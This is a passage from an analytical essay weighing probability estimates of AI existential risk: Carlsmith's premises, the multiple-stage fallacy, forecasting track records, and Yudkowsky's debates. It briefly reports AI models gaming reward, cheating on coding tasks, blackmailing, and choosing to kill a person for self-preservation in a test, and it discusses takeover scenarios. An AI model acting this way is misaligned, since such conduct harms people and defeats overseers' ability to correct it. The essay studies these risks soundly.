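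Muehlhauser and Hibbard admit that this goes "a bit beyond" Drexler's definition, but it goes well beyond it. Tsiolkovsky's equation covers every rocket because every rocket has to conserve momentum, whereas the theorems cover only agents that resemble AIXI, and no law of nature requires a real AI to do so. The theorems did point to a real problem, since AI systems trained by reward sometimes find ways to score well without doing the task. But they can't show how often, or to what extent, a real system will do this.

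Armstrong and colleagues found the same gap in an influential paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Omohundro argued that an AI with almost any goal, even winning at chess, would try to protect itself and acquire resources, because both would help it reach the goal. Armstrong and colleagues divide this argument into a weak claim that such an AI could behave this way and a strong claim that it very likely would. They consider the weak claim nearly certain, but the strong one needs further assumptions, for example that the AI pursues its goal single-mindedly. Many people turn down power and money, even though they are intelligent and have goals.

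They apply the same distinction to the claim that AI would be dangerous unless somebody programmed it exceptionally well. They also argue for taking the claim seriously because critics had repeatedly proposed easy solutions and its proponents had pointed out a flaw each time. This record is a good reason to distrust the next easy solution, but it is much weaker evidence that the danger is likely, because a claim can survive every objection people have thought of and still fail for a reason nobody has considered, as the plan to build with diamond did in Nottingham.

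## How much confidence can a long argument support?

Omohundro's argument, like most arguments about superintelligence, needs several assumptions to all be true. Cegłowski distrusts arguments that depend on many assumptions, and arithmetic seems to support him. If an argument has ten independent steps and each has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If each step has a 95% chance, it is about 60%. To be 90% sure that all ten are true, one has to be about 99% sure of each.

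The word "independent" matters because the probability of the conclusion depends on whether the steps tend to be true together, as well as on how many there are. If the ten steps at 90% are either all true or all false, the chance that they are all true is 90%. If exactly one of them always fails, and nobody knows which, the chance is zero. Whatever the pattern, an argument that needs all its steps can't make its conclusion more probable than its weakest step.

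### Six premises about power-seeking AI

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at Open Philanthropy, applied this arithmetic to AI in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He split the worry into six premises about the years up to 2070 and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that plans, understands power, and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
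| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of the AI that people use seeks power and does over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

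Carlsmith called the resulting 5% a lower bound, because AI could cause a catastrophe without all six premises being true, and said he would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He didn't trust the figure much. When he used low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his own best guess moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. He also felt that detailed visions of the future usually turn out wrong, and he noted that most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

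In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, without the 2070 deadline. AI has advanced so fast since 2021 that 65% now looks low for the first premise. But raising it to 95% and leaving the other premises unchanged brings the product to only 7.5%, because most of the doubt is about what AI systems would do and whether people could stop them.

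Open Philanthropy asked other people to review the report, and Carlsmith published their probabilities in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021). Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, put the overall probability at 65%. David Thorstad, the philosopher who argues against an intelligence explosion, put it at 0.00002%, or one in five million. Thorstad accepted that such AI would probably be possible by 2070. Nearly all of the difference comes from two of Thorstad's other estimates: 0.1% for the premise that safe versions would be much harder to build, and 0.5% for the premise that humans would permanently lose power.

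Thorstad (2026) explains part of this scepticism in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Instrumental convergence is the usual name for Omohundro's idea that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to seek power. Thorstad argues that the argument for catastrophe needs a strong version of this idea, and that none of the leading defences establishes it. If Thorstad is right, the plausibility of the other premises helps little, because the argument needs all of them to be true.

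### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks that multiplying probabilities in this way is a "doomed methodology", according to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on a reference site he helped to start. In the entry's main example, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages in August 2015 that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, which comes to about 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave Trump 75%, and he won the nomination.

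Arbital accepts that a low probability for Trump may have been reasonable in advance. The mistake was to think that a candidate who had survived four stages would still have only an even chance at the fifth. Anyone who watched Trump survive them would have concluded that he was a stronger candidate than Silver believed. It is hard to revise an estimate that much when the earlier successes are only imagined.

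People also avoid extreme probabilities, so adding steps lowers the final estimate whatever the subject. And they forget that the same outcome may come about in other ways. Trump never had to pass Silver's last stage, a fight at the party convention, because he had already won enough delegates.

An example with made-up numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose a town wants a new swimming pool. The council has to approve it, the government has to give a grant, and a builder has to finish the work. The economy is equally likely to be strong or weak. Each step has a 90% chance of success in a strong economy and 30% in a weak one, so each step taken alone has a 60% chance.

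1. Someone who treats the steps as independent multiplies 60% by itself three times and gets 22%.
2. But if the council approves the pool, the economy is probably strong, so the chance of the grant rises to 75%. If the grant arrives too, the builder's chance rises to 84%. The right answer is 60% × 75% × 84%, or 38%.
3. A rich resident might pay for the whole pool. If there is a 10% chance of this whenever the town's own plan fails, the total is 44%.
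4. A cautious forecaster who knows all about the economy, but takes ten points off each step to be safe and forgets the rich resident, gets 24%.

So these errors can easily halve an estimate. The opposite error, which inflates an estimate, is just as easy to make. Suppose the mayor lists ten other people who might pay for the pool and gives each a 5% chance. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one pays is 40%. If they are all waiting to see whether the same factory closes, the chance could be as low as 5%. Someone who lists many ways a superintelligence could take over and treats them as independent may overestimate the total chance in the same way, because all of them might require the same unproven ability.

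### Which side has to multiply?

Nate Soares thought Carlsmith had committed the multiple-stage fallacy. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he points out that someone who wants to look reasonably uncertain will give each of n steps about 50%, so the final probability will be about 1 in 2ⁿ. That is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between them. Carlsmith had also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%, but he warned that he was already used to his original numbers. Soares gave the three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. With all six premises he got 69%, and he took the difference as a sign that he too had been setting his numbers too low.

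Soares then applied the same method to the case for survival. Suppose survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, an easy technical problem and a competent research culture. Someone who gives these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% ends up with a 22.5% chance of survival. Here the optimists' argument is the long one, because it needs every condition to hold. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares, posting as So8res (2022), argued that most possible futures end in ruin. He put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes at over 90%.

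Carlsmith replied that this argument depends on humanity needing all three things, which is far from certain. People might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, for example. He thinks some claims do consist of many separate parts, such as a prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. It takes judgement to distinguish these from claims that only seem to have many parts because somebody has divided them up. He also admitted that he might have treated two of his own premises as more separate than they are, because AI that has already done a trillion dollars of damage may also be able to take over.

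Yudkowsky also criticized the programmer Jeff Kaufman, who had multiplied the probabilities of a long list of steps to estimate whether cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) would work. Yudkowsky called this an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman answers that he had estimated each probability on the assumption that the earlier steps had succeeded, and that he had wanted cryonics to work. He adds that businesses often estimate how many people will become customers by multiplying steps, and that this works better than guessing the total directly. He says it would take many more examples than Silver's and his own to find out whether the method usually helps.

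Kaufman is right that this is a question for evidence, although a business can look up how many past visitors got through each step, and Carlsmith had no such records for his premises. "Doomed" is too strong, because multiplying the probabilities is valid if each one properly assumes the earlier steps, and it makes people show where they disagree. Soares's criticism is a decent reason to think that Carlsmith's 5% was too low, but a poor reason to believe 90%, because an estimate that is biased downwards could be off by a little or a lot. To reach 90% with six premises, one would need to be more than 98% sure of each on average. Soares's case for 90% therefore depends on the claim that ruin will happen unless several things go right, and he and Carlsmith disagree about that claim.

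### What if the argument itself is wrong?

Every probability in Carlsmith's table could be reasonable and the table could still leave out something important. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, deal with this problem. They were writing about safety reports for particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. When a report concludes that the chance of disaster is one in a billion, they say, it gives the chance of disaster *if the report's argument is sound*. To get the chance of disaster itself, one has to allow for a mistake. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then:

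P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)

Suppose an argument, if sound, makes a claim 99% likely. You think there is an 80% chance that the argument is sound, and you would give the claim a 10% chance if it isn't. Your overall probability for the claim should be 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or about 81%. The same rule applies to arguments that something is very unlikely.

| The argument gives | Chance it is sound | Your estimate if it isn't | Your answer |
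|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 80% | 10% | 81% |
| 99% | 50% | 10% | 55% |
| 99% | 80% | 50% | 89% |
| One in a million | 80% | 10% | 2% |
| One in a million | 99% | 1% | 0.01% |

Doubt about an argument lowers a very high probability estimate by many percentage points. It raises a very low estimate by only a point or two, but that can make the estimate thousands of times larger.

Serious mistakes are common enough for this to matter. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but it is about 4.5 billion years old. Nobody then knew that radioactive rocks produce heat, and Kelvin also wrongly assumed that heat moves through the Earth's interior only as it does through a solid. Simple slips are common too. Ord and colleagues cite research showing that hospital staff get 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend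 on them. Sceptics about superintelligence also make slips, as titotal did with the two apples and Heninger did with the pinball.

One of the collider reports used about 30 steps to conclude that the chance of turning the Earth into a strange form of matter was below two in a billion a year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3%, over a million times larger than the risk the report had calculated. Most mistakes would not mean that the Earth was in danger. The report did contain a flaw, because it relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth. Even if such disasters were common, anyone alive to consider the evidence would be on a planet that had survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected calculation gave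 an even lower risk.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports similarly extreme confidence from the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ when discussing whether a newer collider could make a dangerous black hole. No human argument is reliable enough to justify a number like that on its own. But the analysis Mangano had published with a colleague was stronger than a single long chain of reasoning, because it had backup arguments. Black holes that small should evaporate at once. If they don't, they should keep an electric charge, and then charged ones made by cosmic rays would have become stuck in the Earth long ago, and the Earth has survived. If that is wrong too, any that could eat the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. The danger is real only if all three arguments fail.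 If each had a one in ten chance of failing, independently of the others, all three would fail one time in a thousand.

### Applying the doubt to both sides

Suppose a reader of MIRI's work decides that its argument, if sound, makes extinction 95% likely unless governments act. If the reader thinks there is a 70% chance that the argument is sound, and would put the risk at 10% if it isn't, their overall estimate should be about 70%. To reach 90%, they would have to be 94% sure that the argument contains no serious mistake. That is a lot of trust to place in reasoning about machines that nobody has built. MIRI could reduce the doubt with independent backup arguments, as the physicists did, and its supporters offer several. But many of these arguments come from the same few people and assume the same picture of a machine that single-mindedly pursues a goal, so they might all fail together.

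Thorstad's estimate of one in five million is more vulnerable to errors in the argument. If there is a 5% chance that Thorstad has misjudged the premises, and in that case Carlsmith's original 5% is about right, the risk is one in 400, over ten thousand times higher. Landgrebe and Smith's claim that machines can never match people is more vulnerable still, because it allows no chance that their argument is wrong.

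Someone may already have allowed for mistakes when stating a probability, in which case it would be wrong to adjust it again. Extreme probabilities can also be justified. Ord and colleagues quote Yudkowsky's remark that if nobody could correctly predict probabilities below one in a million, nobody could run a lottery. A lottery organiser knows how many tickets there are, but nobody knows anything comparable about superintelligence, so an estimate of 99% or one in a million needs far more support than either side has given.

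### Are these numbers worth anything?

The adjustment needs a probability to use if the argument fails, and the 10% used above was only an assumption. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think no such probability has any real basis. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they consider three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic.

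One way to estimate a risk is to count similar cases, as car insurers do, but human extinction caused by AI has no close precedent. Another is to calculate from a reliable theory. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a giant asteroid impact because they have seen thousands of small ones and understand the physics that connects small impacts to large ones. We have no such theory for AI, and extrapolating from small accidents doesn't help. A trend line for deaths caused by AI would probably give a tiny chance of extinction, as titotal observes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, but it would describe today's technology instead of the kind people fear. That leaves personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers".

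Narayanan and Kapoor question whether a good record on other questions is a reason to trust someone's judgement about extinction. They argue that skill at predicting elections may not carry over, and that ordinary records can't reveal whether a person exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an estimate below 1%. If the two answer different questions from each other, about events across the full range of probabilities, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to see which is better.

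That result depends on the design of the comparison. A test of only rare events would work much faster. If someone gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and the 1% is right, there is only a 5% chance that none of them happens. But skill at forecasting those events still may not carry over to superintelligence, because none of them would be much like its arrival.

AI as Normal Technology also argues on political grounds that a government that wants to restrict people's freedom, for example by banning the open release of AI models, owes them reasons they can examine, and that a forecaster's guess is not such a reason. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. They don't claim that probabilities for unique events are meaningless.

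### Deciding without a number

Bayesians usually reply that refusing to name a probability doesn't remove the need to decide. Suppose a safety rule would cost $5 billion and would certainly prevent an accident costing $1 trillion. Judged by money alone, the rule is worth having if the chance of the accident is above 0.5%. A minister who rejects it on those grounds is acting as if the chance were lower, even without naming a probability.

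*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers warned before the 1986 launch that it was dangerous, but NASA went ahead, and all seven people on board died. As with AI, the engineers had no large set of trials to draw on, only rough and contested judgements. The paper argues that we have to use such judgements when a choice is unavoidable and doing nothing is one of the options. But the engineers had some evidence from earlier flights, on which hot gas had damaged the seals that worried them. There is no evidence as direct for superintelligence.

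Molly Hickman of the forecasting site Metaculus also defends using such probabilities in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). One benefit she cites is accountability, since people can track who keeps making accurate predictions about AI progress. That is a good reason to put numbers on questions that will be answered soon, but a weaker reason to put one on extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a figure such as 10% can look like a measurement when it is an opinion. Their preferred policies avoid the problem for a while, since hospitals should protect their computers whatever the probability of extinction. But some choices can't wait for a policy that everybody would support anyway. They wrote that restricting AI development was likely to increase the risk of extinction. In a comment at AI Snake Oil, where the essay first appeared, Aryeh Englander asked how they could know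 that if forecasts are so unreliable. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That is a reasonable political principle for governments to use when the evidence is poor, but it is not evidence that the danger is small.

### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Scott Alexander gave the name "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy" to the argument that since nobody has any idea what will happen, everything will be fine. His Astral Codex Ten post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* responds to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had written that nobody foresaw the effects of printing or of fossil fuels, that extinction by AI was one distant possibility among many, and that "we should take the plunge".

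Alexander asks the reader to imagine an alien starship 100 miles long approaching Earth. People wouldn't know what to expect, but they wouldn't conclude that it was safe. Someone could list a hundred things the aliens might want, only one of which is killing everyone, but that wouldn't make the risk 1%, because the items needn't be equally likely.

He also doubts that the outside view can settle the matter. None of about a hundred major inventions has wiped out humanity, which suggests a risk near zero. But he says that each more intelligent human species wiped out the one before it, which suggests a risk near 100%. His second example is weaker than he suggests, since fossils show that *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* lived in the same part of Africa for hundreds of thousands of years.

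Cowen didn't quite say that all would be well, and he made one point that Alexander doesn't answer. He argued that it is easier to describe how something could be destroyed than how it could keep working, so people who keep imagining the future in detail may talk themselves into pessimism. The warning is fair, since the rationalist community has discussed these scenarios for over twenty years. It is a reason to discount the feeling that disaster is the natural outcome, but nobody can use it to work out how large the risk is.

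Alexander makes a similar mistake in the other direction when he says that total uncertainty about a statement means giving it 50%. This treats true and false as equally likely just because there are two of them, which is what he had just told Cowen not to do. If the possibilities are that AI kills everyone, takes control but spares people, or does neither, the same rule gives 33% for extinction. (His own estimate at the time was also 33%, but he said he had reached it by thinking about the question.) Nobody is totally uncertain about AI anyway, since people know something about how companies train these systems, how the systems misbehave, and how governments respond to accidents.

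Deep uncertainty therefore counts against confidence in either doom or safety. It doesn't make every probability in between equally good, or prevent people from acting. Carlsmith's range of 1% to 40% is wide, but a government that would pay for outside safety tests at either end doesn't need to narrow it first. A worldwide halt to AI development would be much more costly, and someone who favours it at 40% might well oppose it at 1%.

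## What did the community predict, and what happened?

We can check a forecaster's other predictions even though we can't check whether the chance of extinction is nearer 1% or 40%. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that Yudkowsky and Soares give readers almost nothing to check in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which they regard as the closest thing to a standard statement of the case for doom. Both sides have money at stake. Barnett and his co-authors founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all valuable work, while Yudkowsky and Soares work at MIRI, which depends on donors who share their fears.

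### Can anything count against the theory?

In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current training methods would give a superintelligence goals quite unlike ours, and that it would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. They compare training with evolution. Someone watching our distant ancestors could hardly have guessed that natural selection would produce a species that loves ice cream. Similarly, they say, nobody can predict what goals a trained AI will pursue once it has more power.

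Barnett and colleagues think this is a poor comparison. Natural selection can change only an animal's genes, which contain none of what the animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the procedure companies use to train AI, directly adjusts every connection in the network. They think training is more like bringing up a child. A child who grows up where everyone thinks it's wrong to lend money at interest will very probably come to think so too.

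Their main complaint is a lack of evidence. By their count, the chapter on why AI would have the wrong goals includes a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary company and its AI, Mink, but practically no research on real models. They want to know what the theory predicts about the weaker systems people already use, and don't demand evidence from an actual hostile superintelligence. They also complain that whenever new evidence seems to go against Yudkowsky and Soares, the pair say their theory allowed for it all along.

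Friendly chatbots don't reassure Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue that companies train a model until it talks that way, so its talk reveals little about its goals. Barnett and colleagues reply that when a coworker brings homemade cookies to the office, a plan to poison everyone would explain the cookies, but nobody believes in such a plan without specific evidence.

A job interview is a closer comparison than the baking example, because we already know a lot about our colleagues before they bake anything. Every applicant claims to be honest, so an employer learns almost nothing from the claim, but would learn a lot from two years of honest work. People now give AI models real work, with access to files and tools, and how the models behave there is better evidence than how they talk. But it isn't evidence about what a model would do if it could take control and get away with it.

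In online material for the book, Yudkowsky and Soares also list cases of AI misbehaving. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail. In a scenario that Anthropic invented, several models chose to kill a person to save themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks, and Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares say a theory of "alien drives" predicts exactly this kind of behavior.

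Barnett and colleagues reply that people do all these things, and that Hitler was a real person. But if both blackmail and baking for the office count as human, it is hard to think of any behaviour that would count against *their* theory. Neither side said in advance which kinds of misbehaviour would be alien and which human, so we can't use the list to choose between the two theories.

S.K.'s LessWrong post *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* answers the essay point by point. S.K.'s example of a drive that does look alien is the spiral-obsessed persona that GPT-4o developed, which told users to post messages about it on Reddit. S.K. also argues that today's models would gain nothing by trying to destroy humanity, since none of them could survive without people. That is plausible, and it would explain why nobody catches them trying. But it also means that pessimists and optimists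 expect the same good behaviour until it is too late to learn anything.

Some defenders of Yudkowsky accept this but say it applies equally to the other side. If two theories agree about everything that happens before superintelligence, nothing that happens before it can refute either of them. This is true, but MIRI's leaders put 90% on one of the theories, and people should be slow to do that when no observation can separate the two.

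The two sides disagree about whether companies can keep correcting AI as it grows stronger, and people might be able to observe the answer. Barnett and colleagues expect AI to spend a long time at an intermediate stage, able to resist control in some circumstances but unable to take over. They compare it to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which can't wipe out humanity. They think companies will find and fix problems during that stage, as happened between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a fix that works on a weak AI may fail on one strong enough to take over, and that people will get only one try. Evidence that models become steadily harder to correct as they grow stronger would favour Yudkowsky and Soares. Neither side has said how much harder or easier it expects correction to become.

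### Ngo asks for a prediction

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, had pressed Yudkowsky on the same subject four years earlier. In a transcript from late 2021, Ngo asks him what expected utility theory has successfully predicted. The theory describes an agent that rates how much it wants each possible outcome, weights each rating by how likely the outcome is, and chooses the action with the highest total. Yudkowsky uses it to argue that a powerful AI would steer the world towards its goals.

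Yudkowsky said there was little to point to, because common sense already covered most of what the theory implies. It predicts, for example, that people want some things more than others, and that someone who can't make money because of a regulation will look for a way around it. Ngo thought any theory could make predictions like these. He said people easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits facts they already know, and that making predictions that could fail is about the only reliable protection against this.

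Yudkowsky compared himself to someone lost in a forest without a map, who should be less sure which way is north than someone with a map but still has to pick a direction and walk. That is a sensible way to act on poor evidence. But in the same conversation he put the chance that some unexpected "miracle" would save humanity at less than 10%, which is too confident for someone whose evidence is that poor.

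In a later session, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed whether Yudkowsky had predicted, between about 2008 and 2015, what AI would be able to do before it reached human level. Yudkowsky could think of nothing in particular, and said his theory didn't imply that he should know such things. He credited "Dario", presumably Amodei, with something like an advance prediction of the abilities of GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had released in 2020. He still doubted that a vastly larger model of the same kind would match a human.

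Yudkowsky did offer one guess that sounds testable, which was that a network trained without much general intelligence would be worse at science than a "village idiot". Although AI has since solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics, he could answer that a model able to do this must have general intelligence. The two men never agreed on how to recognise general intelligence, so nobody can show that the guess was wrong.

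### Yudkowsky's dated predictions

Yudkowsky gave dates much more freely when he was younger. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) collects several of his early forecasts. The table adds three guesses from the first conversation with Ngo.

| Year | What Yudkowsky or his institute expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy the planet by 2010 at the latest | Nobody has built it |
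| 2001 | His team's AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | The team built no such AI |
| 2001 | Flare, a new programming language, would solve problems that no other language realistically could | Flare never caught on |
| 2008 | A small team with little computing power would build an AI that rewrites itself | Large companies led, using enormous amounts of computing power |
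| 2021 | AI would kill everyone before self-driving cars became a commercial product (he later softened this to a very tentative guess) | Waymo sells driverless rides in several American cities |
| 2021 | Online companions with impressively humanlike conversation would not surprise him | Such companions are common |
| 2021 | Economic growth would not leave its usual trend before the world ended | It has not left the trend so far |

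Garfinkel says that he picked bad predictions and that a full list would look better. Yudkowsky was only about twenty in 1999, but Garfinkel still counts the nanotechnology forecast because it resembles his current one about AI. In both cases, someone who had thought a great deal about a new technology gave an unusually high probability of early doom from it. Yudkowsky has disowned everything he wrote before 2003, but Garfinkel says that when Yudkowsky discusses those years, he mostly regrets having missed the danger of AI and says little about having been overconfident.

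### The debate with Hanson

The 2008 prediction comes from Yudkowsky's debate with Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky imagined "a brain in a box in a basement": a few programmers have some deep insights, write an AI clever enough to reprogram itself, and set off an intelligence explosion. When Hanson asked how big the jump might be, Yudkowsky suggested that once the AI had nanotechnology, economic output could plausibly grow by a factor of 10²⁰ in little more than a week.

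That number has some basis in Drexler's calculation that factories could double their capital every 10,000 seconds. Growing by a factor of 10²⁰ takes about 66 doublings, which at that rate would take a little under eight days. So the forecast for the whole economy seems to depend on Drexler's machines working as he described and having enough energy and raw material to keep doubling at full speed.

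Garfinkel thinks Yudkowsky's other arguments are weak support for such an extreme claim. Yudkowsky pointed out that a person's genes fit into less than a gigabyte, that a small change in brain design seems to separate humans from chimpanzees, and that natural selection, a simple process, produced the human mind. These facts suggest that a short program could grow into a mind. They don't show that running the program would take little computation, and evolution ran across a whole planet for billions of years.

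Hanson thought Yudkowsky underrated computing power and "content", meaning the knowledge a system contains. Modern AI has needed huge amounts of both. Hanson also predicted that no single project would leave the rest far behind, and so far he has been right, since in late 2026 several companies have models of similar strength. But he didn't foresee modern AI either. He thought software copies of human brains might well come first, and he expected builders to need many separate tools. Yudkowsky's belief in a general method has proved more accurate, since one broad way of training networks now produces models that converse, write code and prove theorems.

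Yudkowsky told Ngo that he had made his mistake by concentrating on his most interesting argument, that AI would improve itself. Hanson's case for slow progress failed before AI reached that point, "in a more boring way", when companies used thousands of chips and it worked. Yudkowsky still expects AI to improve itself later. He also conceded that if he was wrong about other things, he might well be wrong in the same way.

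### Warnings that came true

Yudkowsky and his colleagues were right to take advanced AI seriously in 2000, when few researchers thought it was worth discussing. Members of the community also warned early that a system trained by reward would look for ways to score well without doing the job, and that an AI with almost any goal would have a reason to avoid being switched off. Researchers have now seen both kinds of behaviour in real models, and Yudkowsky and Soares list several examples. But the warnings didn't include estimates of how often AI would behave this way, and Barnett and colleagues are right that the worst examples are rare.

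Some of the community's early worries assumed that developers would isolate AI more than they did. Its members spent years debating whether a superintelligence in a sealed computer could talk its guard into letting it out. Within months of ChatGPT's release, companies were connecting their models to the internet because customers wanted it.

The community's largest miss was about language models. Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't expect language models to lead the field, or models this capable to be so easy to make friendly. MIRI usually replies to the second point that it doubted whether a clever machine would care what people want, not whether it would understand. Members did make that distinction years before ChatGPT, so they didn't invent it to explain the evidence away. But someone who had read only their early work would hardly have expected hundreds of millions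 of people to use capable and mostly obedient AI for several years.

### The Olympiad odds

In November 2021 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano looked for a disagreement that events would soon settle. They wanted, among other things, a claim that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, but they found no clean disagreement of that kind that would resolve before what Christiano called "the end of days".

Christiano and Yudkowsky bet on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which the world's best school mathematicians attempt six problems over two days. Under the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), an AI had to reach the gold medal standard in any year from 2022 to 2025, within the contest's time limits, and its developers had to have built it before that year's contest. Christiano gave this an 8% chance. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, which Christiano treated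 as exactly 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, normally the sixth.

An AI reached the gold standard at the last opportunity, the 2025 International Math Olympiad. OpenAI announced the result, from an experimental model, on 19 July. The model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, with no tools or internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, according to the conditions quoted in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025). Google DeepMind announced its own gold the following Monday, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. Both models solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth, so the event Christiano had given a 4% chance did not happen.

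The deadline had caused some confusion. Christiano explained on the page of the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he had meant an AI built before the contest, while Yudkowsky had at one point said the end of 2025. The July results met both deadlines, and Christiano confirmed the outcome.

### Scoring the forecasts

The usual way to grade such a forecast is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. If p is the probability and o is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, then:

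Brier score = (p − o)²

A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible scores 1, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Squaring the error penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and it means forecasters get the best score on average by stating what they really believe. Readers who commented on Christiano's post gave two more numbers, a personal estimate of 30% and a betting market price of 40%, which one of them had pushed down from 58%.

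| Forecast of gold by 2025 | Probability | Score, given the gold | Score if there had been no gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 8% | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| A commenter | 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| The betting market | 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Someone who always says 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Yudkowsky beat Christiano, but both did worse than a person who always says 50%. One event can't establish much. If the true chance in 2021 was 12%, their scores would have been the same on average. Still, two of the best-known rationalists expected less from AI here than the betting market did, although critics accuse rationalists of expecting too much. One commenter guessed that most people working on deep learning would also have given a probability above 16%.

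Christiano calculated in advance how much credit the winner should get. Yudkowsky had given the gold twice the probability that Christiano had, so a strict Bayesian who had trusted them equally would now trust Yudkowsky twice as much. If there had been no gold, Christiano would have gained a factor of only 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1. But Christiano added that neither of them had thought very carefully about the question, so it would also be reasonable to change one's mind very little.

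He also said beforehand that a gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a very sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. Committing to these numbers before the result would make it hard for him to claim afterwards that his theory was consistent with any outcome. Ngo wanted this kind of commitment from Yudkowsky, who has the same intellectual background.

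### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

Daniel Kokotajlo, whose 65% was among the highest estimates in the reviews of Carlsmith's report, has put more predictions on record than anyone else in the community. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story of the next five years, told year by year. A LessWrong member graded the first three years in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), and Kokotajlo looks back on the story in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026).

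| Year | Correct | Ambiguous or partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

(The grader's own total row has 8 and 6 in the last two columns, but the yearly figures add up to 9 and 7.)

More than half the predictions came true in full and only a fifth were plainly wrong, which is impressive for a detailed story about a field that changed so much. Errors were more common in the later predictions, with 2 of 19 wrong for the first two years and 5 of 16 for the third. Although he predicted some advances too early, he predicted at least one too late. He expected AI to play the board game Diplomacy as well as human experts in 2025, but in November 2022 Meta's program Cicero finished in the top tenth of regular players in an online league.

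In April 2025, Kokotajlo and his colleagues published a second scenario, AI 2027, in which AI takes over more and more of AI research until superhuman systems are able to seize control in late 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), published by his organisation, the AI Futures Project, found that measurable progress in the first year had moved at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario has AI overtake the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, that would take about 35 months, until early 2028.

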